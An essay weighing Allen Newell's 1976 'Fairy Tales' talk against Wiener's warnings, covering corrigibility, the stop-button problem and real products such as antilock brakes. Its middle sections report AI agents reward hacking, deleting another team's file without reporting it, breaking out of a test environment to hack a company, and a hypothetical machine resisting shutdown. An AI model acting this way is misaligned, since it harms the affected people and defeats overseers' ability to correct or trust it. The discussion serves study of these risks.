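# Allen Newell's "Fairy Tales": a 1976 forecast of intelligence in everyday objects

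## What Newell said in 1976, and what kind of forecast it was

"Fairy Tales" is a talk by Allen Newell (1927–1992), an American computer scientist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence. Newell gave it on 17 September 1976, at a party for the new Whitaker professorships at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, one of which was his. He argued that computers could put intelligent behavior into ordinary objects, such as car brakes and streetlights, and that people could build an "enchanted land" this way. The talk fills four pages in a later printing and contains no data or equations.

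Newell did not usually write this kind of piece. He built the Logic Theorist, one of the first working AI programs, with the social scientist Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom recount in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that on 9 August 1956 it produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. Newell and Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Newell's last large project was Soar, a program meant to model all of human thinking with a single set of mechanisms. Laird and Rosenbloom describe a career spent on one question, the nature of the mind, with occasional diversions.

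### The date of the talk

Citations usually date the text to 1992, but it is from 1976. The full text is in *Mind Matters* (1992), Carnegie Mellon University's booklet for a symposium in Newell's honor. A note at the end gives the day and occasion of the talk and lists its first printing as December 1976, in a periodical called FOCUS. Newell's *Fairytales* (1976), as it was then titled, also filled two pages of that year's SIGART Bulletin, the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group.

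Both of the 1992 printings are memorials. Newell wrote the invitation to the symposium himself, in May, and died on 19 July; his colleagues held the meeting without him in October. In December AI Magazine's *Vol. 13 No. 4* (1992) carried the talk again, behind a remembrance of Newell and the article by Laird and Rosenbloom. (The talk had not been quite forgotten in between. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI who was in the audience, called an interlude in her book *The Universal Machine* (1985) "Fairy Tales", presumably after it.)

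The sixteen years matter because much of what readers took for granted in 1992 did not exist in 1976. The Apple II went on sale in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, became a business in the early 1980s. A speaker who promised intelligence in small, cheap boxes in 1992 could point to personal computers. In 1976, Newell's example of how computers affected ordinary people was a billing service that seemed to have nobody in charge.

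### The argument

Newell starts with the openings of two stories, one about a princess who never laughs and one about an old fisherman beside a sea with hardly any fish, and remarks that his listeners are probably hooked already. He then lists what such stories contain: magic, talking animals (and trees and bridges), villains, trials (usually three), and a happy ending. He later includes a bridge among his examples of intelligent objects, and in his last paragraphs he makes the trials a condition on the whole forecast.

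Newell says experts hold that fairy stories are for children because they teach lessons about the crises of growing up. He agrees about the lessons, but argues that adults are also children with respect to the future. It is as new and hard to understand for them as adult life is for a child, and the changes they see in themselves and their society frighten them. Fairy stories give children some guidance about the trials ahead and assurance that things can end well, and Newell thinks adults need the same.

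The analogy is weak in one respect. Adults can tell a child with authority that growing up can be survived because they have done it, but nobody has lived through the future of technology. Newell partly concedes this. He says it is unclear whether anyone has written fairy stories about the crises of adults, and he asks how the children would ever know.

Newell then says, expecting to shock the room, that the aim of technology, "when properly applied", is to build "a land of Faerie". He admits that this sounds like Pollyanna, and that as an academic he is supposed to be a cynic. He also notes that the few writers who bring technology and fairy stories together nearly always pick dark ones, such as the Sorcerer's Apprentice, where the person who starts the magic loses control of it. He instead calls computing "the technology of enchantment", and insists that he means it literally.

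His reason is that computing has two ingredients. The first is knowledge applied to action to achieve goals, which is what Newell means by a capability for intelligent behavior. He describes programs as "frozen action to be thawed when needed". Somebody works out in advance what to do in a given kind of case, and the machine does it when the case arises. The second is miniaturization, the steady shrinking of computer parts, which was also making them cheaper, faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient. Angel Jordan, who held the other Whitaker chair, had just spoken about miniaturization at the same party.

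Neither would be enough by itself. A clever program on a machine the size of a room is of no use to a brake, and a tiny circuit with no knowledge in it is only a tiny circuit. Put together, they allow a designer to place the program inside the thing whose behavior it governs. That seems to be the literal sense of "enchantment" here: the enchanted objects in the stories act as if they knew something, and an object with a computer in it can be made to act that way too. Newell gives five examples:

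- brakes that know how to stop on a wet road
- instruments that can hold a conversation with their users
- bridges that look out for the safety of the people crossing them
- streetlights that care about whoever stands under them, and know the way, so that nobody gets lost
- little boxes that fill in an income tax return

The two ingredients explain some of the verbs in this list but not all of them. A brake that "knows" how to stop on a wet road needs a sensor and a rule for using its readings, which the two ingredients cover. Knowledge applied to action would also give a streetlight that offers directions, but Newell doesn't explain what would make a streetlight "care". He may have meant only that it would behave helpfully, since he sums up by saying that computing makes it possible to put intelligent behavior into all the "nooks and crannies" of the world.

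He then returns to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and traces the fear in it to two "half-fallacies", his word for common beliefs about technology that are only partly true. One is that technologies are rigid and unthinking, and the other is that they inherently require too great a sacrifice. He answers the first with what he calls conditionality, a machine's ability to adapt its actions to the information it has about the situation. He answers the second by claiming that computing uses up less of the environment as it improves.

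After answering both beliefs, Newell accepts the part of them that he thinks is true. Fairy stories contain great dangers, and the hero has to grow in virtue and understanding before the happy ending. He says the happy ending for computing "will not come automatically and we must earn it", and he thinks his own time is hardly past the "Once upon a time". His last argument is that Prometheus belongs to a tragic myth, not a fairy story, and that in fairy stories the hero has magic friends to help against the giants and witches.

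### Who the experts were

Newell does not name his experts on fairy stories. The most likely candidate is the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, whose *The Uses of Enchantment* (reprinted 1989) first came out in 1976, the year of the talk. Its title includes Newell's key word, "enchantment", and it makes the argument he attributes to the experts, that fairy tales deal with the basic problems of life, above all the struggle to reach maturity. The two men's readings of individual tales also partly agree. Newell takes from Hansel and Gretel the lesson that people must leave home and find their own way, while Bettelheim thinks the tale helps a child who clings to its parents to trust that it will one day master the dangers of the world without them.

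Newell's version of the Frog King, in which the princess must embrace what disgusts her and finds her heart's desire in it, also sounds like Bettelheim. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Uses of Enchantment*, Bettelheim held that tales of animal bridegrooms teach the young to find beauty in a side of life they had learned to be ashamed of. The guide says he also contrasted the myth of Oedipus, which ends in tragedy, with fairy tales, which give the child hope. Newell makes the same contrast in his remark about Prometheus.

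Newell's reading of Jack and the Beanstalk is less close to Bettelheim's. According to SuperSummary, Bettelheim reads it as a story about a boy's sexual development, with the ogre representing the father. Newell's Jack makes three trips and brings home a bag of gold, which runs out; then the hen that lays golden eggs, which Newell calls a technology for satisfying wants; and then the singing harp, which stands for the higher things of life. None of this is Freudian, though Newell might well have left the Freudian reading out because he was speaking at a university party. The link to Bettelheim is therefore likely but unproven.

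If the guess is right, it also helps explain why the forecast has a happy ending. Bettelheim writes that children must be able to believe they can reach a higher form of existence if they master the steps it requires, and that the tales they like most make success seem likely, not just possible. The happy ending is there because the listener needs it. That is a good reason to tell a frightened child a fairy tale, but it isn't evidence about how computing will turn out, so anyone who treats Newell's talk as a forecast has to set the comfort aside and look at what he asserted.

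### Possible, conditional and undated

Newell asserted less than his tone suggests. The talk gives no dates or probabilities. When he describes the enchanted land itself, he speaks only of what is possible. He says that computing "offers the possibility" of intelligence everywhere, that people "could" build the land with it, and that technology "can" be controlled. Near the end he professes faith, but only that the trials *can* be endured successfully. Newell had spoken in this engineer's way before. In a 1955 paper on a chess machine, which Laird and Rosenbloom quote, he wrote that only time and effort separate a good design from the actual machine, then added that his own mechanisms were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work.

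Describing the talk as a prediction that AI will turn out benign therefore overstates it. "Will" is too strong, for the reasons just given. "Turn out" suggests that people need only wait, while Newell says they have to earn the outcome. "Benign" describes the character of the machines, but Newell worries about the character of the hero, who is human. He rules villains out of the central role but doesn't discuss what happens if they get hold of the enchanted technology anyway. This is a real gap in a forecast that depends on the virtue of the people who use the technology.

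Newell had earlier made a very different kind of forecast. In 1958 he and Simon published four predictions of what would happen within ten years, which Gregory Sullivan (1997) reproduces in a mailing list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about what such programs are like.

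The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Sullivan points out that this was 39 years after the prediction instead of ten, and that the match was not for the official title. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the chess program that Newell, Simon and Shaw had running in 1958 never played remarkably well. For the theorem prediction, the closest match Sullivan could think of in 1997 was a program's 1996 proof of a conjecture about Robbins algebras. A person had posed that problem in the 1930s, so the program proved the theorem but did not discover it.

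The ten years allowed in the 1958 predictions had run out eight years before Newell spoke at the Whitaker party, and the world chess champion was still human. Newell did not mention the old predictions, and it is unclear whether they had put him off giving dates. They did give critics something to cite. About twenty-five years after 1958, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, discussing Japan's plans for a new generation of intelligent computers, remarked that not much remained to be done by the standards Simon and Newell had evidently held in 1958, meaning that those standards had been far too low.

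"Fairy Tales" gives no date for its forecast, so nobody can show that a deadline has passed. This protects the forecast but also weakens it. If the enchanted land never arrives, a defender of Newell can always reply that people failed the trials, or that the story is still near its beginning. Only the forecast's parts can be tested. The five objects are specific enough to look for, and in two places Newell writes "will" instead of "could". He says that computers will "ultimately" have room for enough conditionality in a small enough space, and that researchers will know how to make it work. He also says that "for a long time to come" more computing will mean less impact on the environment. Both claims depend only on the engineering, so if they fail, the failure can't be blamed on people lacking virtue.

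## Does an intelligent machine know when to stop?

Norbert Wiener had already made an argument about computers with the dark stories that Newell complained about. Wiener (1894–1964) was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in the journal *Science*, he used the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the fisherman and the jinni, and "The Monkey's Paw" to explain how machines that learn could go wrong. He told the same three tales at more length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

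### Wiener's case

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a sorcerer leaves a boy alone with orders to fill a water barrel. The boy remembers enough of a spell to make a broom fetch the water, but not the words that stop it, and he is close to drowning when his master returns. In the tale of the fisherman and the jinni, a fisherman pulls up a sealed jar, and the jinni inside has sworn to kill whoever frees him.

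"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, is the most important of the three for Wiener's argument. An old couple get a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon afterwards a man comes from the factory where their son works to say that an accident has killed him and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish for their son back, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send it away.

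Wiener thought that magic is dangerous in such tales because it is literal-minded and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The parents never said that the money must not come from their son's death, so the paw met their request exactly. He expected automation to be literal-minded too, especially when the machines could learn. A machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory as its program defines it, even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition includes survival. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea of letting such machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. In a more ordinary example from 1960, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

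Wiener argued that people normally get what they want by feedback. They compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and turn back if it looks wrong. A machine that works much faster than its owner can think leaves no time for this, so the owner may have a working switch and not know until too late that it is time to use it. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over after losing the sense of the body's position.

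Learning makes this worse, because the designer loses track of how the machine reaches its decisions. As evidence, Wiener cited a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training.

Wiener also considered failsafe devices, which make a machine fail in a harmless way. For example, a pump that is going to break down should empty itself rather than explode. He called such devices legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognized. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically steered car without a handle for taking over, but his point was that the handle protects only a driver who can see the danger.

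### Was Newell answering Wiener?

Newell never names Wiener, so the link is an inference, but the overlap is close. In the text that Carnegie Mellon University printed, Newell lists the same three tales, down to the 200 pounds, and in the same order as Wiener's 1960 article. (The 1964 book starts with the jinni.)

Newell objects that writers on technology always leave the jinni hanging in the air and never go on to the proper ending, in which the fisherman tricks him back into the bottle. This complaint also fits Wiener's article, which stops at the jinni's vow, but not his book, in which the fisherman plays on the jinni's vanity, claps the lid back on, throws the jar into the sea and lives happily ever after. Newell may have remembered only the article, or he may have had other writers in mind, since anyone could use these stories. Either way, the missing ending supports his case less than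 he suggests, because the fisherman's survival depends on the jinni's vanity as well as his own quick wits, and nobody can count on a machine being vain.

The two men also read "The Monkey's Paw" differently. Wiener blames the way the wishes are granted, while Newell blames the people making them, who use the first wish foolishly, cause disaster with the second and need the third just to recover. The difference matters because Newell's reply deals only with the apprentice and the broom, and doesn't return to the paw.

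### A bug and no panic button

Newell begins his reply to the first half-fallacy, that technologies are rigid and unthinking, with the broom. He says any computer scientist would see it as a program with a bug, running on a first-generation operating system with no panic button. He adds that even the "poor things" of 1976 no longer got stuck in such loops.

Newell argues that computers in particular need not be rigid, because they can do different things under different conditions. This takes memory, as well as processing for each decision. In the first decades of computing, both were too expensive and programmers didn't know how to manage the complexity, so they built rigid systems. Newell expected miniaturization to make memory and processing cheaper, and research to show programmers how to manage the complexity. Then, he says, the brooms of the world "can know enough to stop when things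 go wrong".

An invented example helps show which problems conditionality fixes and which remain. A cistern holds 100 liters and starts empty. A broom carries a 10-liter bucket, so it fills the cistern in ten trips.

Broom A is Newell's program with a bug. It fetches a bucket, pours it in and repeats this forever. From trip 11 on, it pours 10 liters onto the floor every trip.

Broom B checks the water level before each trip and stops when the cistern is full, after trip 10. One sensor and one test fix everything that was wrong with A. Engineers build many machines like B, such as anti-lock brakes, and Newell was right about this kind of failure.

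Broom C is cleverer than B. Its goal is to make the chance that the cistern is full as high as possible, and it allows for errors in its gauge. After trip 10 the gauge reads "full", and C puts the chance that this is true at 99%. If the cistern is in fact a little short, another bucket would probably make up the difference. Suppose that each extra bucket removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

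| Trips made | Chance that the cistern is full | Water on the floor if the gauge was right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | none |
| 11 | 99.9% | 10 liters |
| 12 | 99.99% | 20 liters |
| 13 | 99.999% | 30 liters |

The chance never reaches 100%, so by C's goal another trip is always better than stopping. C may know about the flood and could calculate the water's depth to the millimeter, but keeping the floor dry isn't part of its goal.

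Solving this requires changing the goal. A better gauge would shrink the gain from each extra bucket but leave it above zero, and even a perfect gauge would only leave C indifferent between pouring and stopping. Suppose instead that a full cistern is worth 1 point and each bucketful on the floor subtracts a hundredth of a point. Trip 11 then gains 0.009 points on average and loses about 0.0099, so C stops after trip 10.

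This works only for the harm the designer thought of. A broom that has to keep the floor dry might still empty the neighbors' well. C has a misspecified goal, one that leaves out something its makers care about, and patching it one harm at a time has the same problem as Wiener's failsafe pump.

Newell's own definition of intelligence doesn't rule C out. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, his Turing Award lecture with Simon, was printed six months before the Whitaker party. It measures a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends" despite variations and difficulties. C does better than B on this measure, because B leaves the cistern short whenever its gauge sticks. The measure doesn't take into account whether anyone wanted the stated end.

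The talk has the same gap. Newell says a conditional machine acts "sometimes this way, sometimes that, as appropriate". B and C both do this, but they differ in what counts as appropriate, which depends on the goal and not on the machine's knowledge. He seems to have assumed that the programmer would supply a sensible goal. That was fair for a program that fills in tax returns, but much less so for the learning machines Wiener had in mind.

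### Pinker's defense

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the fullest later version of Newell's side in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He wrote the essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of responses to Wiener, and discusses the Monkey's Paw directly. He argues against scenarios like broom C on a larger scale, such as an AI that controls the water level behind a dam and floods a town, or one that turns everything in reach into paper clips.

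Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also assume a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He argues that intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends, so these abilities are not extras that engineers might forget to install.

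The second half of this is a good answer to one reading of the old tales, in which an unintelligent machine floods the house because it misunderstood the word "fill". But C didn't misunderstand anything, and it has no conflicting goals to weigh because its designer gave it only one. Pinker himself says, a few pages earlier, that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is arguing, soundly, that clever machines would not naturally want to dominate people. By the same argument, a clever machine would not naturally want to keep the floor dry. It can understand what the apprentice intended and still have no goal that gives it a reason to act on that intention.

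A defender of Pinker could reply that designers should then make "do what I mean" the goal. This is a more promising instruction than "fill the cistern", and a machine that is good at understanding people could follow it well. But it would still be difficult to give the machine that goal and to check that it has it.

Pinker's other argument is that people develop technology step by step, test it before they use it and adjust it after accidents. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. This process is Wiener's feedback with people in the loop, and it is the best reason to expect that engineers will fix most broom-like failures. It works when accidents are small enough to survive and slow enough to notice, but Wiener feared that these conditions would not hold. Pinker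 also relied on the limits of the AI of his day, which he said could not reason in steps, but AI systems can now do so.

### Why a stop button is not a simple addition

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the broom a standard example on Wiener's side. In an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, he says the version in Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, is a much better picture of AI going wrong than the *Terminator* films. The broom carries out its task "all too well", without rebelling or acquiring a will of its own. Soares's broom is therefore an example of C, whereas Newell's is an example of A.

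Newell's panic button solves the problem for broom A, which has no goal that pressing the button would frustrate. Broom C has such a goal. If somebody switches it off after trip 10, the chance of a full cistern stays at 99%, when a few more trips would have brought it almost to 100%. C would therefore expect to lose about 0.01 points if somebody pressed the button. If C knew about the button and could reach it, it would have a tiny reason to keep people away from it, and its goal would give it no reason not to.

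Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper about machines that let people correct them. One possible remedy is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is less than 0.01 points, C still does better by preventing the press. If it is more than 0.01, C does better by shutting down, so it has a reason to press the button itself or to frighten someone into pressing it. If it is exactly 0.01, C is indifferent and has neither incentive, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in any new machine it builds. The four researchers examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

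Newell could answer that his panic button belongs to the operating system, which can stop a program without the program's cooperation. That reply is strong as long as the program can't tamper with the operating system or manipulate the person at the controls, which was true of nearly all software in 1976. The argument of "Corrigibility" applies only to machines capable enough to anticipate the button's use and act to prevent it.

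Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI system until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can leave the system with aims that merely happened to accompany good scores. In that case even a perfectly worded wish would fail, because training would not have made it the machine's goal. They conclude that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The broom shows that great competence and great harm are compatible, but their conclusion also depends on two separate claims: that the machine could overpower all resistance, and that developers would learn too little from earlier and smaller failures. Pinker's record of falling accident rates counts against the second claim.

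### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Companies now use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, so there is some direct evidence. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, as the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest figure, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

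One test case Faisal describes could be a modern version of the broom. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent was like broom A if it didn't know about the other team, in which case a check like B's would have saved the file, and like broom C if it did know.

The low figure supports Newell's side, since one of the most capable models cheats in only 0.8% of runs, and literal-mindedness is therefore evidently not a fixed property of capable machines. The variation within a single company also suggests this, with Gray Swan reporting a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On Wiener's side, a model that cheats in most of its runs was still released to the public, which casts doubt on Pinker's assumption that machines are tested before they are used. Even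 0.8%, or eight runs in every thousand, is a lot for a machine that works fast and without supervision.

Cheating differs from failing to stop, though. Many cheats amount to stopping too early, as if the broom propped up the float in the gauge and left the cistern empty. Both failures come from a gap between the stated goal and the intended one, so the tracker supports Wiener's point about misspecified goals but is only indirect evidence about stop buttons. An incident from July 2026 is more relevant to stopping. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test. Newell's operating system is supposed to prevent such behavior.

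The incident partly supports Newell. Finding a way around a barrier takes a good deal of conditionality, which Broom A lacked and machines now have. But the agents used it to keep pursuing a good test result, as Wiener and Soares would have predicted. A single incident does not show how often this happens in ordinary work, however, and breaking out of a test environment is not the same as resisting an attempt to shut the agents down.

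More information does not reliably stop agents from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round. Nearly all agents copied a teammate's cheat when it was labeled "accepted". Fewer did when it was labeled "rejected", so their behavior did depend on what they knew, as Newell said it would, but most still copied it.

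## The five promised objects, fifty years later

Newell's list of objects is the easiest part of his forecast to check. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI for fifty years, gave the list an early, favorable assessment in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). He quotes all of it at the start of a chapter called *Ubiquitous Artificial Intelligence* and answers that "the magic of AI is everywhere", though maybe not "full AI". His evidence includes thermostats that anticipate temperature changes, robots that vacuum floors, and driver assistance features that slow a car in traffic or detect a drowsy driver.

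Nilsson doesn't go through the five objects, though. He mentions antilock brakes in passing and discusses spoken commands and route finding, but his chapter has nothing on bridges, streetlights or tax returns. He discusses other gadgets instead, some of which he expected only "sometime soon". He also counts as intelligent anything that functions appropriately and with foresight in its environment. That definition includes a good thermostat, so it would have been hard for Newell's forecast to fail.

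A stricter check is whether each ability exists, is common, and serves the person Newell had in mind, such as the driver or the pedestrian under the streetlight. The abilities often meet only some of these criteria.

### Brakes that know how to stop on wet pavement

A driver who brakes hard on a wet road can lock the wheels, so that they stop turning while the car is still moving. Locked front wheels cannot steer, and locked rear wheels can let the car spin. Antilock brakes prevent this in four steps:

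1. A sensor on each wheel measures how fast the wheel is turning.
2. A controller looks for a wheel that is slowing down more abruptly than a whole car could, which means that it is about to lock.
3. A valve releases the brake on that wheel, and the wheel picks up speed.
4. The system reapplies the brake and repeats the cycle many times a second, as long as the driver keeps pressing the pedal.

These brakes are a clear example of what Newell called conditionality. They adjust to what the wheels are doing, so the driver can do the same thing on every road.

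Anti-lock braking was also an old idea by September 1976. According to Hagerty's *Anti-lock Brakes*, a history from a classic-car company, Ford introduced an electronic system on two models in late 1969, at about $195. The engineering paper *Evolution of Sure-Track Brake System* explains that the system controlled only the rear wheels because Ford's engineers had weighed reliability, drivers' skill and commercial acceptance as well as performance. Chrysler's Sure-Brake, for the 1971 Imperial, controlled all four wheels. *The Chrysler "Sure-Brake"* (Douglas and Schafer, 1971) describes thousands of stops at maximum deceleration on every surface available. Earlier brake tests had always ended when the car began to skid.

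Sure-Brake worked, but it cost about $350, and probably fewer than 5% of Imperial buyers chose it. Chrysler dropped it after 1973, and Mercedes-Benz did not release its better-known system until 1978. Chrysler had therefore invented and sold brakes that could stop on wet pavement before Newell promised them, but he was right that they would spread.

Regulation helped antilock brakes spread, though not smoothly. The United States required them on trucks and trailers until a court struck down the requirement in 1978, according to a letter from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The agency's final rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1995) introduced a new requirement for medium and heavy vehicles. In cars, antilock brakes became common ahead of regulation. At least 55% of each year's new cars in the United States had them from 1994 on, and in 2011 a rule on electronic stability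 control, which builds on antilock brakes, extended them to the rest.

The measured effects are in Kahane and Dang (2009), *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a NHTSA evaluation that also covers light trucks and vans. On the test track, the brakes did exactly what Newell wanted. Expert drivers made 494 straight-line panic stops with four-wheel systems switched on, and not one vehicle slewed sideways. With the systems off, vehicles slewed in 106 of 276 stops on wet asphalt or concrete. Antilock brakes also shortened the typical stop on those wet surfaces by 14%. (On gravel they lengthened it by 28%, because a locked wheel piles up gravel in front of itself and a rolling one doesn't.)

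Antilock brakes had mixed results on real roads. In crash data from 1995 to 2007, cars with the brakes had 6% fewer crashes overall. On wet, snowy or icy roads, their drivers were at fault in 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles. But the brakes had almost no effect on the total number of fatal crashes. They reduced fatal collisions with pedestrians, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

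Nobody has explained this convincingly, and Kahane and Dang say they still have no good explanation. One suspicion was that drivers didn't know how to use the new brakes, and in the mid-1990s safety groups taught them to "stomp, stay, and steer". The lessons may have helped, since the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes was smaller in later data than the 28% found early on, but it did not disappear.

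I think it is fairest to Newell to say that the brake could stop the car as he promised, but the driver needed more than that.

Electronic stability control adds to this by braking individual wheels to keep the car pointed where the driver steers. An earlier NHTSA evaluation estimated that it reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%. Together, the two systems multiply the original risk by 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70, a 30% reduction.

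Automatic emergency braking goes beyond Newell's list, since it controls when the car brakes as well as how. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, matched vehicle records with police crash reports from 16 states. It compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind, which their own brakes could hardly prevent. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the newest. PARTS's later *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

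Carmakers have an interest in such results. Few new cars lack the system, so the estimate for the newest models also depends on an assumption about trends. But the partnership counted every car built with emergency braking, even if the driver had turned it off, which would make the system look weaker than it is. The bigger limitation is that the version that detects pedestrians cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in vehicles by only 9%.

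### Instruments that converse with their users

In 2010, Nilsson's example of a conversing machine was Vlingo, a telephone program whose makers invited users to say "pizza places in Pittsburgh". More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them talk or write to it in ordinary language.

However, it arrived in a different form from the one Newell described. An instrument that converses with its user would presumably be something like a voltmeter that can discuss its own readings. Most people instead have a general assistant that can discuss voltmeters, and nearly everything else, but isn't connected to a voltmeter. Unlike a voltmeter, whose reading depends on the voltage, an assistant can produce a fluent answer that has no basis.

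How much this matters depends on how often an assistant guesses instead of answering "I don't know". Suppose two assistants each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 36 of the other 40, while the second guesses wrongly on two and answers "I don't know" to the rest. The second would be far closer to an instrument, because its user could rely on nearly every answer it gave.

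Conversation serves some users especially well. In *Ambient Multimodality*, Carbonell (2007) pointed out that people who are driving or cooking have much the same trouble with a keyboard as people with certain physical disabilities. Equipment for disabled people had been expensive because few people bought it, and Carbonell expected products for the much larger number of busy people to bring the price down.

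### Bridges that watch out for those who cross them

The collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis shows what a bridge would need to watch for danger. It fell into the Mississippi in August 2007, killing 13 people. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the collapse to gusset plates, the steel plates that join the beams, which a 1960s design error had left too thin. The replacement opened in 2008 with several hundred sensors that measure conditions such as strain, vibration and temperature.

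The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed in January 2022, injuring several people but killing nobody. The bridge was a few years old when Newell gave his talk, and it carried Forbes Avenue, which also runs past Carnegie Mellon. In a 2024 report, the same board attributed the collapse to corrosion in one of the legs and the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations for maintenance and repair.

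Nobody had noticed the design error in Minneapolis in forty years, but inspectors had told Pittsburgh about the corrosion year after year, and the main problem there was that the city didn't act. Some knowledge was missing there too, since the board also criticized the quality of the inspections and found errors in the calculation of how much load the bridge could carry. Still, a sensor would have added one more warning to the many the city already had.

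Newell's bridge was supposed to watch out for people, which takes more than measuring strain. It would also need either a barrier it could lower by itself or an owner who reliably responded to its warnings. An automatic barrier would sometimes close a busy road on a false alarm, and a reliable response depends on budgets and staff. Some bridges now have sensors, but most American bridges still depend on periodic inspections by people, and the owner of even the best-instrumented bridge still decides what to do.

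### Streetlights that care and know the way

San Diego came close to building Newell's streetlight, at least in hardware. Starting in 2016, the city arranged to put sensors and cameras on about 3,200 streetlights, and officials described the project mainly as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. Police began using the video in 2018, before most residents knew the lights had cameras. After protests, the mayor cut off access in 2020 until the city could pass rules on surveillance. In 2023 the city council approved a new network of about 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers, this time openly for police use.

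Video from one of these streetlights might help someone who is attacked under it. But that person cannot ask the streetlight for help, find out what it has recorded or switch it off. The system serves the city and the police, and passers-by benefit only as far as those institutions care about them.

The streetlights don't give directions either, but phones and cars do. As Nilsson explains, a navigation program treats a map as a network of places joined by roads and searches it for a good path. A common method adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left, and tries the routes with the lowest total first. For a long trip, the program can search only the major roads and then fill in the smaller ones near each end. The program doesn't need to run in a streetlight, and a phone goes wherever its owner goes, while a city would have to install and maintain a talking streetlight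 on every corner.

### Little boxes that make out your income tax

A tax program fits Newell's phrase "frozen action" almost perfectly. Specialists turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies those that match the taxpayer's answers. Tens of millions of Americans use such programs, and the argument has been about who should own them.

In 2024 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, tested its own free filing program, Direct File, in 12 states. It expanded the program to 25 states in 2025, and taxpayers used it to file nearly 300,000 returns that year. That November the agency told the states that it would not offer Direct File in 2026. Taxpayers can still choose among commercial programs, some of them free, but the sellers' interests differ somewhat from the taxpayers'. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, agreed in 2022 to pay $141 million to settle claims by the states that it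 had steered people who qualified for free filing toward paid products.

Sweden and Denmark have come nearer to what Newell wanted, though without a box. Their tax agencies fill in most of each return with figures they already receive from employers and banks, then send it to the taxpayer to check.

### Where the intelligence went

| Object | Does the ability exist? | Is it common? | Does it serve the person Newell had in mind? | Where is most of the computing? |
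|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In the car |
| Conversing instruments | Yes, as general assistants | Yes | Yes, when they don't guess | In data centers |
| Watchful bridges | They measure but rarely act | No | Only if the owner acts | On the bridge and in engineers' offices |
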